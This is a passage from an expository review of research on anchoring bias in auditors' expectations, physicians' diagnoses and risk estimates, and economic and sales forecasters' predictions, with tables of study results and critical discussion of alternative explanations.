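In their other task, Kinney and Uecker looked at how far a balance could be from what an auditor expected before she would investigate it. These results were also consistent with anchoring, and Kinney and Uecker warned that it could be important for auditors to form expectations without considering the client's recorded values. Pike and colleagues list four later studies, published between 1985 and 1999, in which auditors who saw the unaudited balance made estimates closer to it. The effect appeared whatever the financial trend in the accounts and however much information from earlier years the auditors had.

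In several of these experiments, auditors who had seen the balance asked for additional information about as often as those who hadn't, so anchoring didn't seem to make them less diligent. But the researchers never gave them that information and couldn't tell how the auditors would have used it.

Pike and colleagues took this next step with 59 seniors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had an average of about four years' experience. The seniors read a case, based on a real audit, about a manufacturer and saw three years of its audited accounts. The company reported a gross profit of $20.026 million for the current year, about 15 percent more than the year before. This was $1 million too high because management had not updated its standard costs (the planned costs it used to value production) to match its actual costs.

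Thirty-one of the seniors, chosen at random, had the current year's unaudited figures when they formed their expectation of gross profit. The other 28 got them only afterward. Everyone then learned that the audit manager considered the change in gross profit significant and wanted it investigated. They received five possible causes, two innocent and three errors, with the result of one audit test for each, and chose the most likely cause.

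| | Saw the client's figures first | Formed an expectation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Average distance from the client's figure | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| First rating of the client's figure (1 = materially misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Ranked the test of standard costs as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the correct cause | 4 of 31 | 15 of 28 |

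The last two rows show that the early figures affected how the seniors used evidence as well as what they expected. Although everyone had the same five test results, those who had seen the client's figures first rated the innocent causes as clearly more likely than the errors, while the others' ratings showed no reliable difference. Six seniors who had seen the figures first picked out the most important test, but only two of those six named the right cause. In the other group, 16 picked out that test and 14 of them named the right cause. The seniors who saw the figures first were right 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five causes.

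Pike and colleagues explain this by selective accessibility, arguing that facts that fit the client's figure would also favour innocent causes. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't require it. A senior who expected $19.7 million has only a small difference to explain when the client reports $20 million, so she has good reason to think an innocent cause more likely. Any process that moved her expectation towards the client's figure would have had the same effect.

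The problem could be worse in real audits than in the experiment, where the manager's request forced all of the seniors to investigate. An auditor whose expectation nearly matches the client's figure would normally have no reason to investigate. Pike and colleagues cite a finding that 82 percent of managers' review comments led to more audit work, so such requests are realistic. But a manager who has seen the same two numbers might not make one.

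### Is the client's figure a reasonable hint?

Outside the experiment, a client's figure is an informative anchor. Companies build their accounts from records of actual sales and purchases, and most balances are presumably about right. An auditor working from last year's totals may not know that the client has raised its prices. If she wanted the best estimate of gross profit, she should give the client's figure a good deal of weight, probably more than her own.

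The experiment supports this. With the $1 million error removed, the correct gross profit was about $19.0 million. The seniors who had seen the client's figures came slightly closer to it, overestimating by $0.7 million on average, while those who hadn't seen them underestimated by $0.9 million.

But the auditor's job at this stage is to find out whether the client is wrong, and an expectation that leans on the client's figure is a poor instrument for that. Call the client's figure *C* and the expectation she would have formed without it *A*. If she gives the client's figure a weight of *w*, her expectation becomes *A* + *w*(*C* − *A*), and the gap that she compares with her threshold is

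*C* − [*A* + *w*(*C* − *A*)] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *A*).

The gap between an auditor's estimate and the client's figure is her warning sign, and it shrinks in proportion to the weight she gives that figure. The average estimate of the seniors who saw the figures was about 85 percent of the way from the other group's average of $18.1 million to the client's $20.0 million. An auditor who always shifted her estimate this far, and who investigated only gaps above $1 million, would accept a balance unless it was almost $7 million away from what she would otherwise have expected.

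Some of that movement may not have been anchoring. The seniors in the first group saw the current year's other unaudited figures as well as gross profit. If those figures showed that sales had grown, the seniors could sensibly expect a higher profit without relying on the reported one. To isolate the effect of reported gross profit, a researcher would have to give both groups all the other figures and withhold gross profit from one group.

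It is better for the auditor to form her own expectation before using the client's figure. She then compares the two and investigates any material difference. In her final conclusion, she can weigh the client's records according to how reliable they have proved.

### Last year's file

Auditors who don't look at the client's new figure usually start from last year's. In the experiment, an auditor could estimate this year's profit by applying the trend in sales growth to last year's sales, then applying the company's usual profit margin. This gave $18 million to $18.8 million, depending on the assumptions. Last year's audited profit, about $17.4 million, is also an informative anchor, and unlike the client's new figure, it can't have been affected by this year's mistakes.

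Relying on history has a drawback when the business has really changed. Even the top of that range was below the correct profit of $19.0 million. If the client had reported its profit correctly, the average senior in the second group would still have found it about $0.9 million higher than expected, which is close to the error that the researchers treated as material. An auditor who relies on history will therefore sometimes investigate an honest client that has had a good year. This may be acceptable, since an unnecessary inquiry usually does less harm than a missed misstatement, but the number of unnecessary inquiries grows with the number of balances tested.

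The same reasoning applies to the audit plan. Copying last year's list of tests is sensible if the client's risks haven't changed, but not if, for example, the client has started selling online and the plan still concentrates on cash in its shops. A similar plan two years running doesn't by itself show anchoring, because the risks may also have been similar. A researcher has to find clients whose risks changed and check whether their auditors' plans changed with them.

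The conference paper *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* uses records of real audits, rather than laboratory experiments, to examine auditors' risk assessments, audit fees and changes of auditor. It reports that auditors acted more conservatively when clients looked riskier in relative terms, after controlling for the clients' actual risk. As with court records of prosecutors' demands, some of the apparent bias could reflect things the auditors knew that the data don't record.

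### When management supplies the category

An auditor can also inherit a label from the client. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002, requires managers of listed companies to assess their own internal controls. When a control fails, they have to classify how serious the failure is. If they choose the most serious category, a material weakness, they can't call their controls effective, so they have a motive to choose a milder one.

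Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, found in an experiment that management's own rating of a control weakness influenced the auditors' ratings. They call management the "first mover" and the auditor the "second mover". As with an account balance, the auditor learns the client's answer before forming her own.

Earley and colleagues connect this to the curse of knowledge, people's inability to ignore information they have already processed. If they are right, telling auditors to disregard management's rating probably won't be enough. Judges similarly found it hard to disregard inadmissible evidence.

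First impressions of people can have a similar effect. The American Accounting Association's *Impact of First Impressions and Supervisor Preferences on Auditor Risk Judgments* summarizes an experiment by Holderness and colleagues (2022) with 124 practising auditors, whose risk judgments depended on their first impression of the client's staff. A supervisor who cared about effectiveness could reduce the influence of that impression. The effect is closer to anchoring on an early diagnosis than to anchoring on a number. The experiment suggests that supervisors could help correct it, although a supervisor with other priorities might make it worse.

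### Swiss auditors

Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, tested several audit judgments in an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland and again found anchoring. Firm size, experience, and knowledge of anchoring and behavioural research all appeared to influence the effect. They conclude that auditors who know about biases are less prone to them.

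*Anchoring and Adjustment Effects on Audit Judgements* (Hunziker and Keimer, 2017) describes Dario Himmelsbach's master's thesis, which reported the experiment. The participants came from more than ten firms and all of Switzerland's language regions, with equal numbers of assistants and managing auditors. The statistical evidence for anchoring was weakest for the going-concern judgment, which is whether the company can stay in business for the foreseeable future. Hunziker and Keimer infer that Swiss auditors are less prone to anchoring on essential questions. That could be true, but a weak result in a sample of this size could also come from chance, or from more varied answers to that question.

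The claim about awareness has a similar weakness. Only 30 percent of the participants, about 25 people, said they knew about behavioural research, and they were split between a control group and an experimental group. Their knowledge was not randomly assigned either, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. A student project by Chen, Li and Loong (2008), *Mitigation of the anchoring effect in an electronic audit setting*, found that forewarning auditors did not by itself reduce anchoring in their ratings of control risk. Henrizi and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks were much simpler than a real audit, and Smith and Kida's review of earlier work found that biases often shrink when auditors do familiar tasks.

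### Forming an expectation first

The Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019) notes that, under auditing standards, inquiry alone does not give sufficient evidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement. For estimates, such as the likely cost of future warranty claims, the American standard (AS 2501, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) and the international one (ISA 540) give auditors three main options, which they can combine. They can test how management made its estimate, develop an independent expectation, or see what happened after the date of the accounts. Neither standard requires an independent expectation for every estimate.

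Auditors commonly review management's process, according to *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*. This works badly if the process leaves something out. Suppose a company estimates its warranty costs from a list of products that omits a new model. Checking more lines, or even recalculating all of them, won't reveal the missing one. In such cases, the standards require tests that could find the omission. An independent expectation based on total sales might do so, because it doesn't start from management's list.

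Pike and colleagues tested directly whether forming the expectation first helps, and 54 percent of the seniors who did so found the right cause, compared with 13 percent of those who didn't. But the experiment used only one case, in which the client was wrong, so it can't show how often seniors who formed their expectation first would have blamed an error when the balance was correct. They might well have done so, given how low their expectations were. They were also given five possible causes, one of which was right, whereas an auditor in the field may have to think of the right cause herself. Even with this help, almost half of them missed it.

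The rule is also hard to follow. A survey by Greg Trompeter and Arnold Wright, which Pike and colleagues cite, found that auditors typically have the current year's unaudited balances while they perform analytical procedures. An expectation they form at that point isn't independent, because they have already seen the client's figures. For the procedure to work as it did in the experiment, the team would have to prepare the expectation before those figures arrive, or give the job to someone who hasn't seen them.

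## Physicians: risk estimates and the triage note

By the time an emergency doctor meets a patient, a nurse has usually written down why the patient came, and a family doctor may have sent a letter suggesting a diagnosis. Like the auditor with a client's figure, the doctor starts from someone else's answer. Two studies of this concern pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can kill, and it is hard to diagnose because many milder illnesses share symptoms such as breathlessness and chest pain.

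### An arbitrary percentage

For *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 461 family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The doctors read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain, a slight fever, shortness of breath and a fast heartbeat. Some details suggested an embolism and others counted against it. Each doctor first said whether her chance of having one was above or below a given figure, which was 1 percent for some doctors and 90 percent for others. Their own estimates then averaged 23 percent after the low anchor and 53 percent after the high one. The anchoring index is 30/89, or about 0.34, close to that for the wheel of fortune.

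The doctors also ticked what they would do next, from waiting to prescribing an anti-clotting drug. Brewer and colleagues scored each doctor by the most aggressive step they chose: 1 for waiting, 2 for ordering a test, and 3 for treating the woman or sending her to hospital. The anchor made almost no difference to these scores, although it had more than doubled the average estimate.

This is puzzling because doctors who gave higher estimates did choose more aggressive steps. If the high anchor raised the estimates, it should also have led to more treatment. The statistical analysis shows why it didn't. With every effect measured in standard deviations, the anchor's total effect on treatment is

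0.51 × 0.46 − 0.24 ≈ −0.01.

The anchor's effect on the estimate is 0.51, and the relation between estimate and treatment among doctors who saw the same anchor is 0.46. The −0.24 means that, among doctors who gave the same estimate, those who had considered 90 percent chose less aggressive steps than those who had considered 1 percent.

Brewer and colleagues favour the explanation that two effects on the urge to treat cancel out. Considering a 90 percent risk brings to mind evidence of an embolism, which raises both the estimate and the urge to treat. But it also makes a risk of, say, 50 percent feel low by comparison, which reduces that urge.

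A simpler explanation is that the anchor changed the numbers the doctors wrote but not how worried they were. If so, a doctor who wrote 40 percent after considering 90 was probably less worried than one who wrote 40 percent after considering 1, and so treated less. The scale distortion account would predict this. The journal's editor suggested something similar, that some other variable, such as a tendency to worry, affects both estimates and treatment. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

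The choices were also coarse. Of the 174 doctors whose answers Brewer and colleagues scored, 112 went no further than ordering a test. A doctor who scans anyone with a risk above 10 percent would scan this woman whether her estimated risk was 23 percent or 53 percent. The anchor might have changed more decisions if the woman's risk had been near the level at which doctors start testing or treating.

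Even if a doctor's own choice stays the same, Brewer and colleagues point out that the doctor might tell a patient a figure that is too high, and the patient might act on it. Anchors also moved patients' own estimates, though by less than the doctors'. In a companion experiment, 81 people with HIV estimated the chance that a partner would become infected after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43 percent after an anchor of 1 percent and 64 percent after an anchor of 90 percent. Again, the anchor had no reliable overall effect on what they would advise the partner to do.

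The researchers also tried to make some of the doctors more careful. They told them that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and asked for a written justification. These doctors gave almost the same estimates as the others, 21 versus 24 percent after the low anchor and 54 versus 53 percent after the high one. They were about half as likely to reply, though those who did were similar to the others in age and experience.

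### Heart failure in the triage note

The best evidence on whether doctors anchor on a first label at work comes from Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*. They used records of 108,019 visits to emergency departments for American veterans between 2011 and 2018. All the patients were short of breath and already had a diagnosis of congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Either heart failure or an embolism can cause breathlessness.

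A triage nurse records the reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. The nurse usually wrote something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1 percent of cases the note also mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared the two groups among patients who saw the same doctor, adjusting for age, medical history, heart rate and other recorded differences.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
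|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most to the argument because doctors would have been right to test patients whose notes mentioned heart failure less often if those patients had fewer embolisms. But within 30 days doctors had diagnosed an embolism in about 1 percent of patients with and without the mention, so it seems to have carried little or no information about embolism. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher for patients with the mention. Their risk could therefore have been as much as about a fifth lower, but doctors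 tested them about a third less.

The 30-day result also suggests that doctors found these embolisms late. When the note mentioned heart failure, they diagnosed 2 of the eventual 43 embolisms during the emergency visit. When it did not, they diagnosed 231 of 1,081, or 21 percent. At that rate, they would have found about nine of the 43.

All of this assumes that the embolisms were already there when the patients arrived. Ly and colleagues reason that a clot would go on causing breathlessness until someone found it. But some clots could have formed later, for example during a hospital stay. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more admissions for it in the previous year (0.9 on average, against 0.5), so they may have been more likely to be admitted again. If some of them developed clots in the hospital, fewer had an embolism at the emergency visit than the 30-day figure implies,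 and some of the lighter testing was justified. The figure could also be too low, because an embolism that nobody ever tests for doesn't appear in the records.

Ly and colleagues concede two other explanations, one of which is patient cueing. A man who thinks his heart failure is getting worse may tell both the nurse and the doctor, in which case he influences the doctor himself and the note only records his opinion. They can't rule this out, but they observe that the patient's opinion would then predict embolism no better than the note does.

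The other explanation is that the patients differed in ways the records don't show. A doctor can see that a patient is coughing blood, which suggests an embolism, or that both legs are swollen, which suggests heart failure. A nurse may know that a patient comes in with worsening heart failure every few months. The recorded differences were large. Of the patients with heart failure in the note, 52 percent had chronic lung disease, against 69 percent of the others, and 14 percent had a fast heart rate, against 21 percent. Adjusting for these and other factors reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points. If unrecorded signs had really pointed away from embolism, the patients with heart failure in the note should also have had fewer embolisms within 30 days, which the study didn't find. This makes the anchoring explanation more plausible, but the inference depends on the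 same assumption about when the clots formed.

If the estimates are right, the effect on patients was small. A difference of 0.15 percentage points in 4,392 visits means that over eight years, doctors found about seven embolisms later than they might have. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

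### Referral letters and earlier reports

Doctors don't always follow a suggested diagnosis. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns in Rotterdam six invented referral letters. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. On a scale where 1 is fully correct, the 39 interns in the main analysis averaged 0.57 after a right suggestion, 0.51 after a wrong one and 0.46 after none, differences that chance could easily explain. But they listed fewer alternative diagnoses when the letter suggested a diagnosis, averaging 1.52 after a right suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one, compared with 1.85 after none.

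The interns were, if anything, more accurate with a wrong suggestion than with none, so the experiment was probably too small to measure accuracy well. Its results still fit the idea that doctors consider fewer alternatives when given a suggested diagnosis, even when the suggestion doesn't change their answer.

A suggestion can also help a doctor who wouldn't have thought of the right disease. Without help, 2 of 12 interns recognized a twisted ovary, compared with 6 of 12 when the letter suggested it. In a randomized trial with simulated patients, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, found that suggestions helped practising family doctors. But family doctors may use a list of suggestions mainly for reassurance. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) suggests that doctors who see their own first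 diagnosis on the list may take it as a sign that they are on the right track.

An earlier diagnosis can stay in a patient's file for years. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), a review of errors in reading mammograms, includes the case of a 43-year-old woman whose calcium deposits a radiologist read as benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and surgeons removed an early-stage cancer. The review lists overreliance on previous reports as a common source of anchoring, though one case can't show whether the 2015 report delayed the diagnosis.

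It is harder to say how often anchoring causes diagnostic errors. A systematic review by Saposnik and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligent Agent Architecture and Clinical Decision-Making in the Healthcare Sector* (2024) summarizes, put the share of physicians who showed anchoring at anywhere from 5.9 to 87.8 percent. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) describes a registry study of patients whom doctors sent to an ordinary ward but moved to intensive care within 48 hours. Among the cases from 2019 in which the diagnoses didn't match, anchoring was the most prominent bias. Such studies start with patients who got worse, and someone has to decide afterwards which bias was responsible. Laura Zwaan and colleagues found that even experts in diagnostic error often disagree about which biases were present in a case.

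### Changing what the doctor sees first

Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors a patient's signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Nobody seems to have tested this in a randomized trial. Hospitals could do so by having some triage nurses record only symptoms, then comparing tests, delays and later diagnoses between the two groups of patients.

The wording of symptoms can also steer a doctor. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, had 39 emergency physicians read one of two versions of an embolism case with the same clinical facts. One version opened with the textbook signs in technical language, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered them through the text as "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110. The version affected whether physicians listed embolism among their three most likely diagnoses,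 and those who read the textbook version were more likely to put it first. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain (the odds ratio for putting embolism first was 13.6, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 85.9). But the result suggests that a nurse who avoids naming a diagnosis could still point a doctor toward one through her choice of words.

Removing the diagnosis would also remove information, and emergency doctors' diagnoses are usually right. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026) found that the emergency department and the ward of a Swiss hospital disagreed on the diagnosis for 52 of 515 patients. The 90 percent agreement overstates accuracy if ward doctors sometimes adopted the first diagnosis without checking it. A triage nurse, who has done no tests, is probably right less often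 than an emergency doctor.

A compromise is to delay showing doctors the diagnosis. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (2026) recommends that surgeons take a history and examine the patient before looking at the scan, since a visible tear may otherwise dominate their thinking even when the patient has little pain. Having auditors form an expectation before they see the client's figure is the same remedy, and it has the same practical difficulty, because the scan or the referral letter often arrives first.

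A doctor handing over a patient can also pass on what remains uncertain. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (2026) recommends stating which results are pending, why they matter and who should act on them. For example, a doctor would write that a scan is pending to exclude an infected, blocked kidney. Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students* that doctors often leave such uncertainty unstated.

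### A first category and a first number

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a suggested diagnosis works differently from an arbitrary number. A suggested disease gives a doctor a hypothesis, and she may then look for evidence that supports it, whereas being told that she is seeing her 47th patient of the day doesn't bring any disease to mind. They discuss a 2025 Spanish experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a patient's suggestion of a serious diagnosis influenced physicians' own diagnoses. Martínez and Martínez say the result could reflect anchoring, confirmation bias or both, because nobody recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand.

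The line between the two is less sharp than this example suggests. The Iowa doctors' 90 percent was a number, but it was about a named disease, and on the selective accessibility account even a number makes people look for facts that fit it. Still, Martínez and Martínez usefully propose checking whether doctors order tests that could support the suggested diagnosis and neglect tests that could support another. The veterans' records show this pattern, with more blood tests for heart failure and fewer tests for embolism.

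The Iowa and veterans' studies differ in too many ways to allow a direct comparison of numbers and categories as anchors. The Iowa study used an arbitrary number in a questionnaire, while the veterans' study used nurses' notes about real patients. A fairer comparison would give doctors the same case with either "heart failure" or "70 percent chance of heart failure" at the top.

Still, the two studies suggest why a wrong category may be harder to correct than a wrong estimate. An Iowa doctor whose estimate was too high would usually still order a scan, and the result would correct the estimate. A doctor who accepts heart failure as the explanation may never order the test that could show an embolism. These patients all have heart failure, so the test she does order for it will often be abnormal. She may take that result as confirming the note, although the patient could also have a clot.

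## Forecasters: last month's value and the software's forecast

A doctor may never find out that she missed an embolism, but an economic forecaster learns within weeks how far off she was. Government agencies and survey firms publish figures such as retail sales every month, so researchers can look for anchoring by comparing years of forecasts with the published figures, without running an experiment. If forecasters lean too far toward an earlier number, their errors should follow a predictable pattern.

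### Last month's figure

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for this pattern in American data from the early 1990s to 2006. Before each release, the company Money Market Services asked professional forecasters what figure they expected. Investors used the average answer, known as the consensus forecast, to judge whether the published figure was a surprise.

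Campbell and Sharpe treat the consensus *F* as a mixture of the best available forecast, *E*, and an anchor, *H*, which is last month's value or the average of the last three:

*F* = *λE* + (1 − *λ*)*H*.

Nobody can observe *E*, but if it is right on average, the equation can be rearranged to predict the surprise, which is the published figure minus the forecast:

average surprise = *γ*(*F* − *H*), where *γ* = (1 − *λ*)/*λ*.

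Suppose an index stood at 100 last month, the best forecast for this month is 110, and forecasters give last month's value, the anchor, 40 percent of the weight. They will forecast 106, so they will underestimate the rise, and they would underestimate a fall in the same way. The index will average 110, so the average surprise will be 4 points, or two-thirds of the 6-point gap between the forecast and last month's value. Campbell and Sharpe estimated this ratio, *γ*, from the surprises and used it to calculate the weight on the anchor, which is *γ*/(1 + *γ*).

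Last month's value is an informative anchor, but the best forecast already takes it into account. Any extra weight on it is therefore a mistake. These are the estimates for six of the ten series, using whichever anchor fitted better:

| Monthly figure | Anchor | *γ* | Weight on the anchor | Share of the variation in surprises explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | Last month | 0.71 | 42% | 12% |
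| New home sales | Last month | 0.53 | 35% | 5% |
| Durable goods orders | Last three months | 0.49 | 33% | 13% |
| Consumer prices | Last three months | 0.26 | 21% | 15% |
| Retail sales | Last month | 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| Industrial production | Last month | 0.14 | 12% | 7% |

The estimates were positive and statistically reliable for eight of the ten series. One of the two exceptions was consumer prices without food and energy, which forecasters expected to rise by 0.2 percent in 117 of 176 months, so there was little variation to study.

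Forecasters might simply be timid and predict small changes whatever happened last month. To check this, Campbell and Sharpe let the forecast and the anchor have separate effects on the surprise. Anchoring implies that the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. For consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74. Campbell and Sharpe could clearly reject the prediction only for prices excluding food and energy.

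### Whether markets noticed

If the surprises are partly predictable, investors could adjust for the predictable part. Campbell and Sharpe split each surprise into the part their equation predicted and the remainder, then measured how US Treasury yields moved from five minutes before a release to ten minutes after it. Investors who accepted the consensus forecast without adjusting it would have reacted equally to both parts.

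Bond yields did not react equally to the predictable and unpredictable parts of surprises. For consumer confidence, a typical surprise moved the two-year yield by 1.69 hundredths of a percentage point if it was unpredictable and by 0.19 if it was predictable. The predictable part had no reliable effect for any series. Some of these estimates were too imprecise to mean much, but in five of eight cases the two reactions differed reliably. Bond traders therefore seem to have expected the forecasters' mistake. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, found a similar bias in forecasts but concluded that the stock market does not adjust for it.

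### Anchoring or better information?

Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that the anchoring found by Campbell and Sharpe is a statistical artifact. They repeated the test on 23 series and again found positive, reliable values of *γ* for 16 of them. But using these estimates to correct the forecasts hardly improved them.

The correction can use only what a forecaster could have known at the time, so Hess and Orbe estimated *γ* from the previous ten years, corrected the next forecast, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. The correction reliably improved the forecasts for two series, consumer confidence (by about 8 percent) and durable goods orders (by about 6 percent), but reliably worsened them for two others, payroll employment and the trade balance.

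They also compared the forecasters with statistical models that used only the past values of each series. The forecasters' errors were smaller for all 23 series, and reliably smaller for 20. Their advantage came partly from other economic news, such as surveys of manufacturers published earlier in the month. Hess and Orbe therefore divided *γ* into a part due to misusing the past values of the series and a part due to this other news. The second part made up more than half of *γ* in 11 of the 16 series, and they take this as evidence that the test mistakes well-informed forecasters for biased ones.

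That interpretation is hard to accept. If a forecaster made full use of her additional information, the test could not predict her errors, and her *γ* would be zero however much she knew. In Hess and Orbe's formula, additional information raises *γ* mainly when the outcome moves further than the forecasters allowed for. Their figures for consumer confidence imply that the index moved almost twice as far, on average, as the additional information had moved the forecast. These forecasters had useful information but adjusted their forecasts only about half as far as it warranted, as anchored forecasters would.

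The failure of the corrections is better evidence against a large bias, but it isn't decisive. Even with hindsight, the best correction reduced the typical error by only about 8 percent, and a gain that small can easily disappear when *γ* has to be estimated from ten years of noisy data. For consumer confidence, estimates of *γ* ranged from −0.3 to 1.4 depending on the decade. The bond market's behaviour also counts against Hess and Orbe. If the consensus were fully efficient, the whole surprise would be news and yields should react to all of it.

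A better innocent explanation is that a consensus is an average. Suppose last month's value was 100 and each forecaster has her own hint about this month's, which is about as reliable as last month's value, so she sensibly forecasts the midpoint of the two. If the true figure is 110, the hints will average about 110, because their errors tend to cancel, but the forecasts will average about 105. The consensus leans toward last month's value even though every forecaster has weighed her evidence correctly.

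To tell this apart from anchoring, researchers would have to study forecasters individually. The gap between a forecaster's forecast and last month's value will predict her own error if she is anchored, but not if she weighs her evidence well. Both pairs of researchers used the average or median forecast, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. Campbell and Sharpe acknowledge that they describe only a "representative forecaster", and that forecasters may also have strategic reasons for the numbers they publish.

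### Company analysts and the industry norm

Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. The number of shares is largely arbitrary. If a company splits every share in two, its earnings per share fall by half while its business stays the same, so there is no reason for the figure to be close to that of other companies.

Cen, Hilary and Wei (2010), in *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market*, propose that analysts nevertheless anchor on the industry's median forecast. They asked six analysts from leading investment banks to imagine two otherwise identical companies. One had earnings of $0.10 a share and 100,000 shares, and the other had $10 a share and 1,000 shares, so their total profits were the same. The industry median was about $1.50 a share. Five of the six thought the first company was more likely to double its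 earnings per share and the second was more likely to halve them.

Actual forecasts show the same tendency. In American data from 1983 to 2005, covering about 2,700 companies in an average month, analysts were more optimistic about companies whose forecast earnings per share were low for their industry. Cen and colleagues measured each error as the forecast minus the actual earnings, divided by the size of actual earnings. Among the smallest companies, the average error was about 25 percentage points higher for those furthest below the industry median than for those furthest above it. Among the largest companies, the difference was only 1.6 points and barely reliable.

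Dividing by actual earnings exaggerates errors for companies that earn very little per share, but Cen and colleagues report that their results hold when they divide by the share price instead. A more serious problem is that companies with low earnings per share may differ in other ways that make analysts optimistic. Stock splits help address this because a split changes earnings per share but not the business. After a split, analysts raised their forecasts more, and were more often too optimistic, than for companies that hadn't split, especially when earnings per share were already low for the industry. But managers choose when to split their shares, and may do so when they expect good news, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment.

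Investors appear to have shared the mistake. Buying the fifth of companies with the highest forecasts relative to their industry and selling the fifth with the lowest would have earned 0.76 percent a month after adjusting for standard measures of risk. This profit shouldn't have existed if stock investors had allowed for the analysts' bias, as bond traders seem to have done with the economists' bias.

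### Planners who change the software's forecast

A company that sells hundreds of products can't have someone forecast sales of each one from scratch. Typically, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, and planners change the forecasts they disagree with, for example because they know about a coming promotion. This software is a simple decision-support system, a system that gives a human decision-maker scores, classifications or recommendations.

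In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 forecasts from four companies, together with the software's original figures and actual sales. Three companies, manufacturers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, forecast monthly and changed between 61 and 92 percent of the software's forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly and changed 8 percent in one group of products and 14 percent in another.

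The planners' changes had very different effects depending on their direction. The errors below are percentages of actual sales, and the averages leave out the most extreme values:

| | Median error, software | Median error, planners | Average error, software | Average error, planners | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
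| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When the manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the average rose, which suggests that many modest improvements came with some very large mistakes. When the retailer raised one, the error doubled. Half of these increases were in the wrong direction, as sales came in below the software's forecast, and another third were in the right direction but too large.

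Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100 percent of sales. But this doesn't affect how often planners moved in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) again reports that increases were much less likely to help than reductions. Planners may also have had reasons to aim high, since an empty shelf can cost a company more than a full warehouse, although those interviewed said they were trying to be accurate.

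Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74 percent of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55 percent of the smaller ones. For the retailer, the figures were 61 and 36 percent. Fildes and colleagues think planners make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they don't. They suggest leaving the software's forecast alone when the information is weak.

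In laboratory experiments, people often change a statistical forecast when they have no information that the software lacks, partly because they see patterns in random variation. Lim and O'Connor found in 1995 that people kept doing this even when a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgment. An averse planner should stay closer to the software's forecast, whereas an anchored one should move further from it.

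The company records also contain some evidence of anchoring. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the planners' remaining errors could be predicted from the software's forecast, recent sales and earlier errors. In seven of ten groups of adjusted forecasts, the planners had given the software's figure too much weight. At the food manufacturer, they would have done better to give it less weight and last month's sales more. Elsewhere the result is harder to interpret, because the analysis had no separate term for general optimism. If planners' forecasts were generally too high, the analysis could have counted some of the excess as too much weight on the software's figure.

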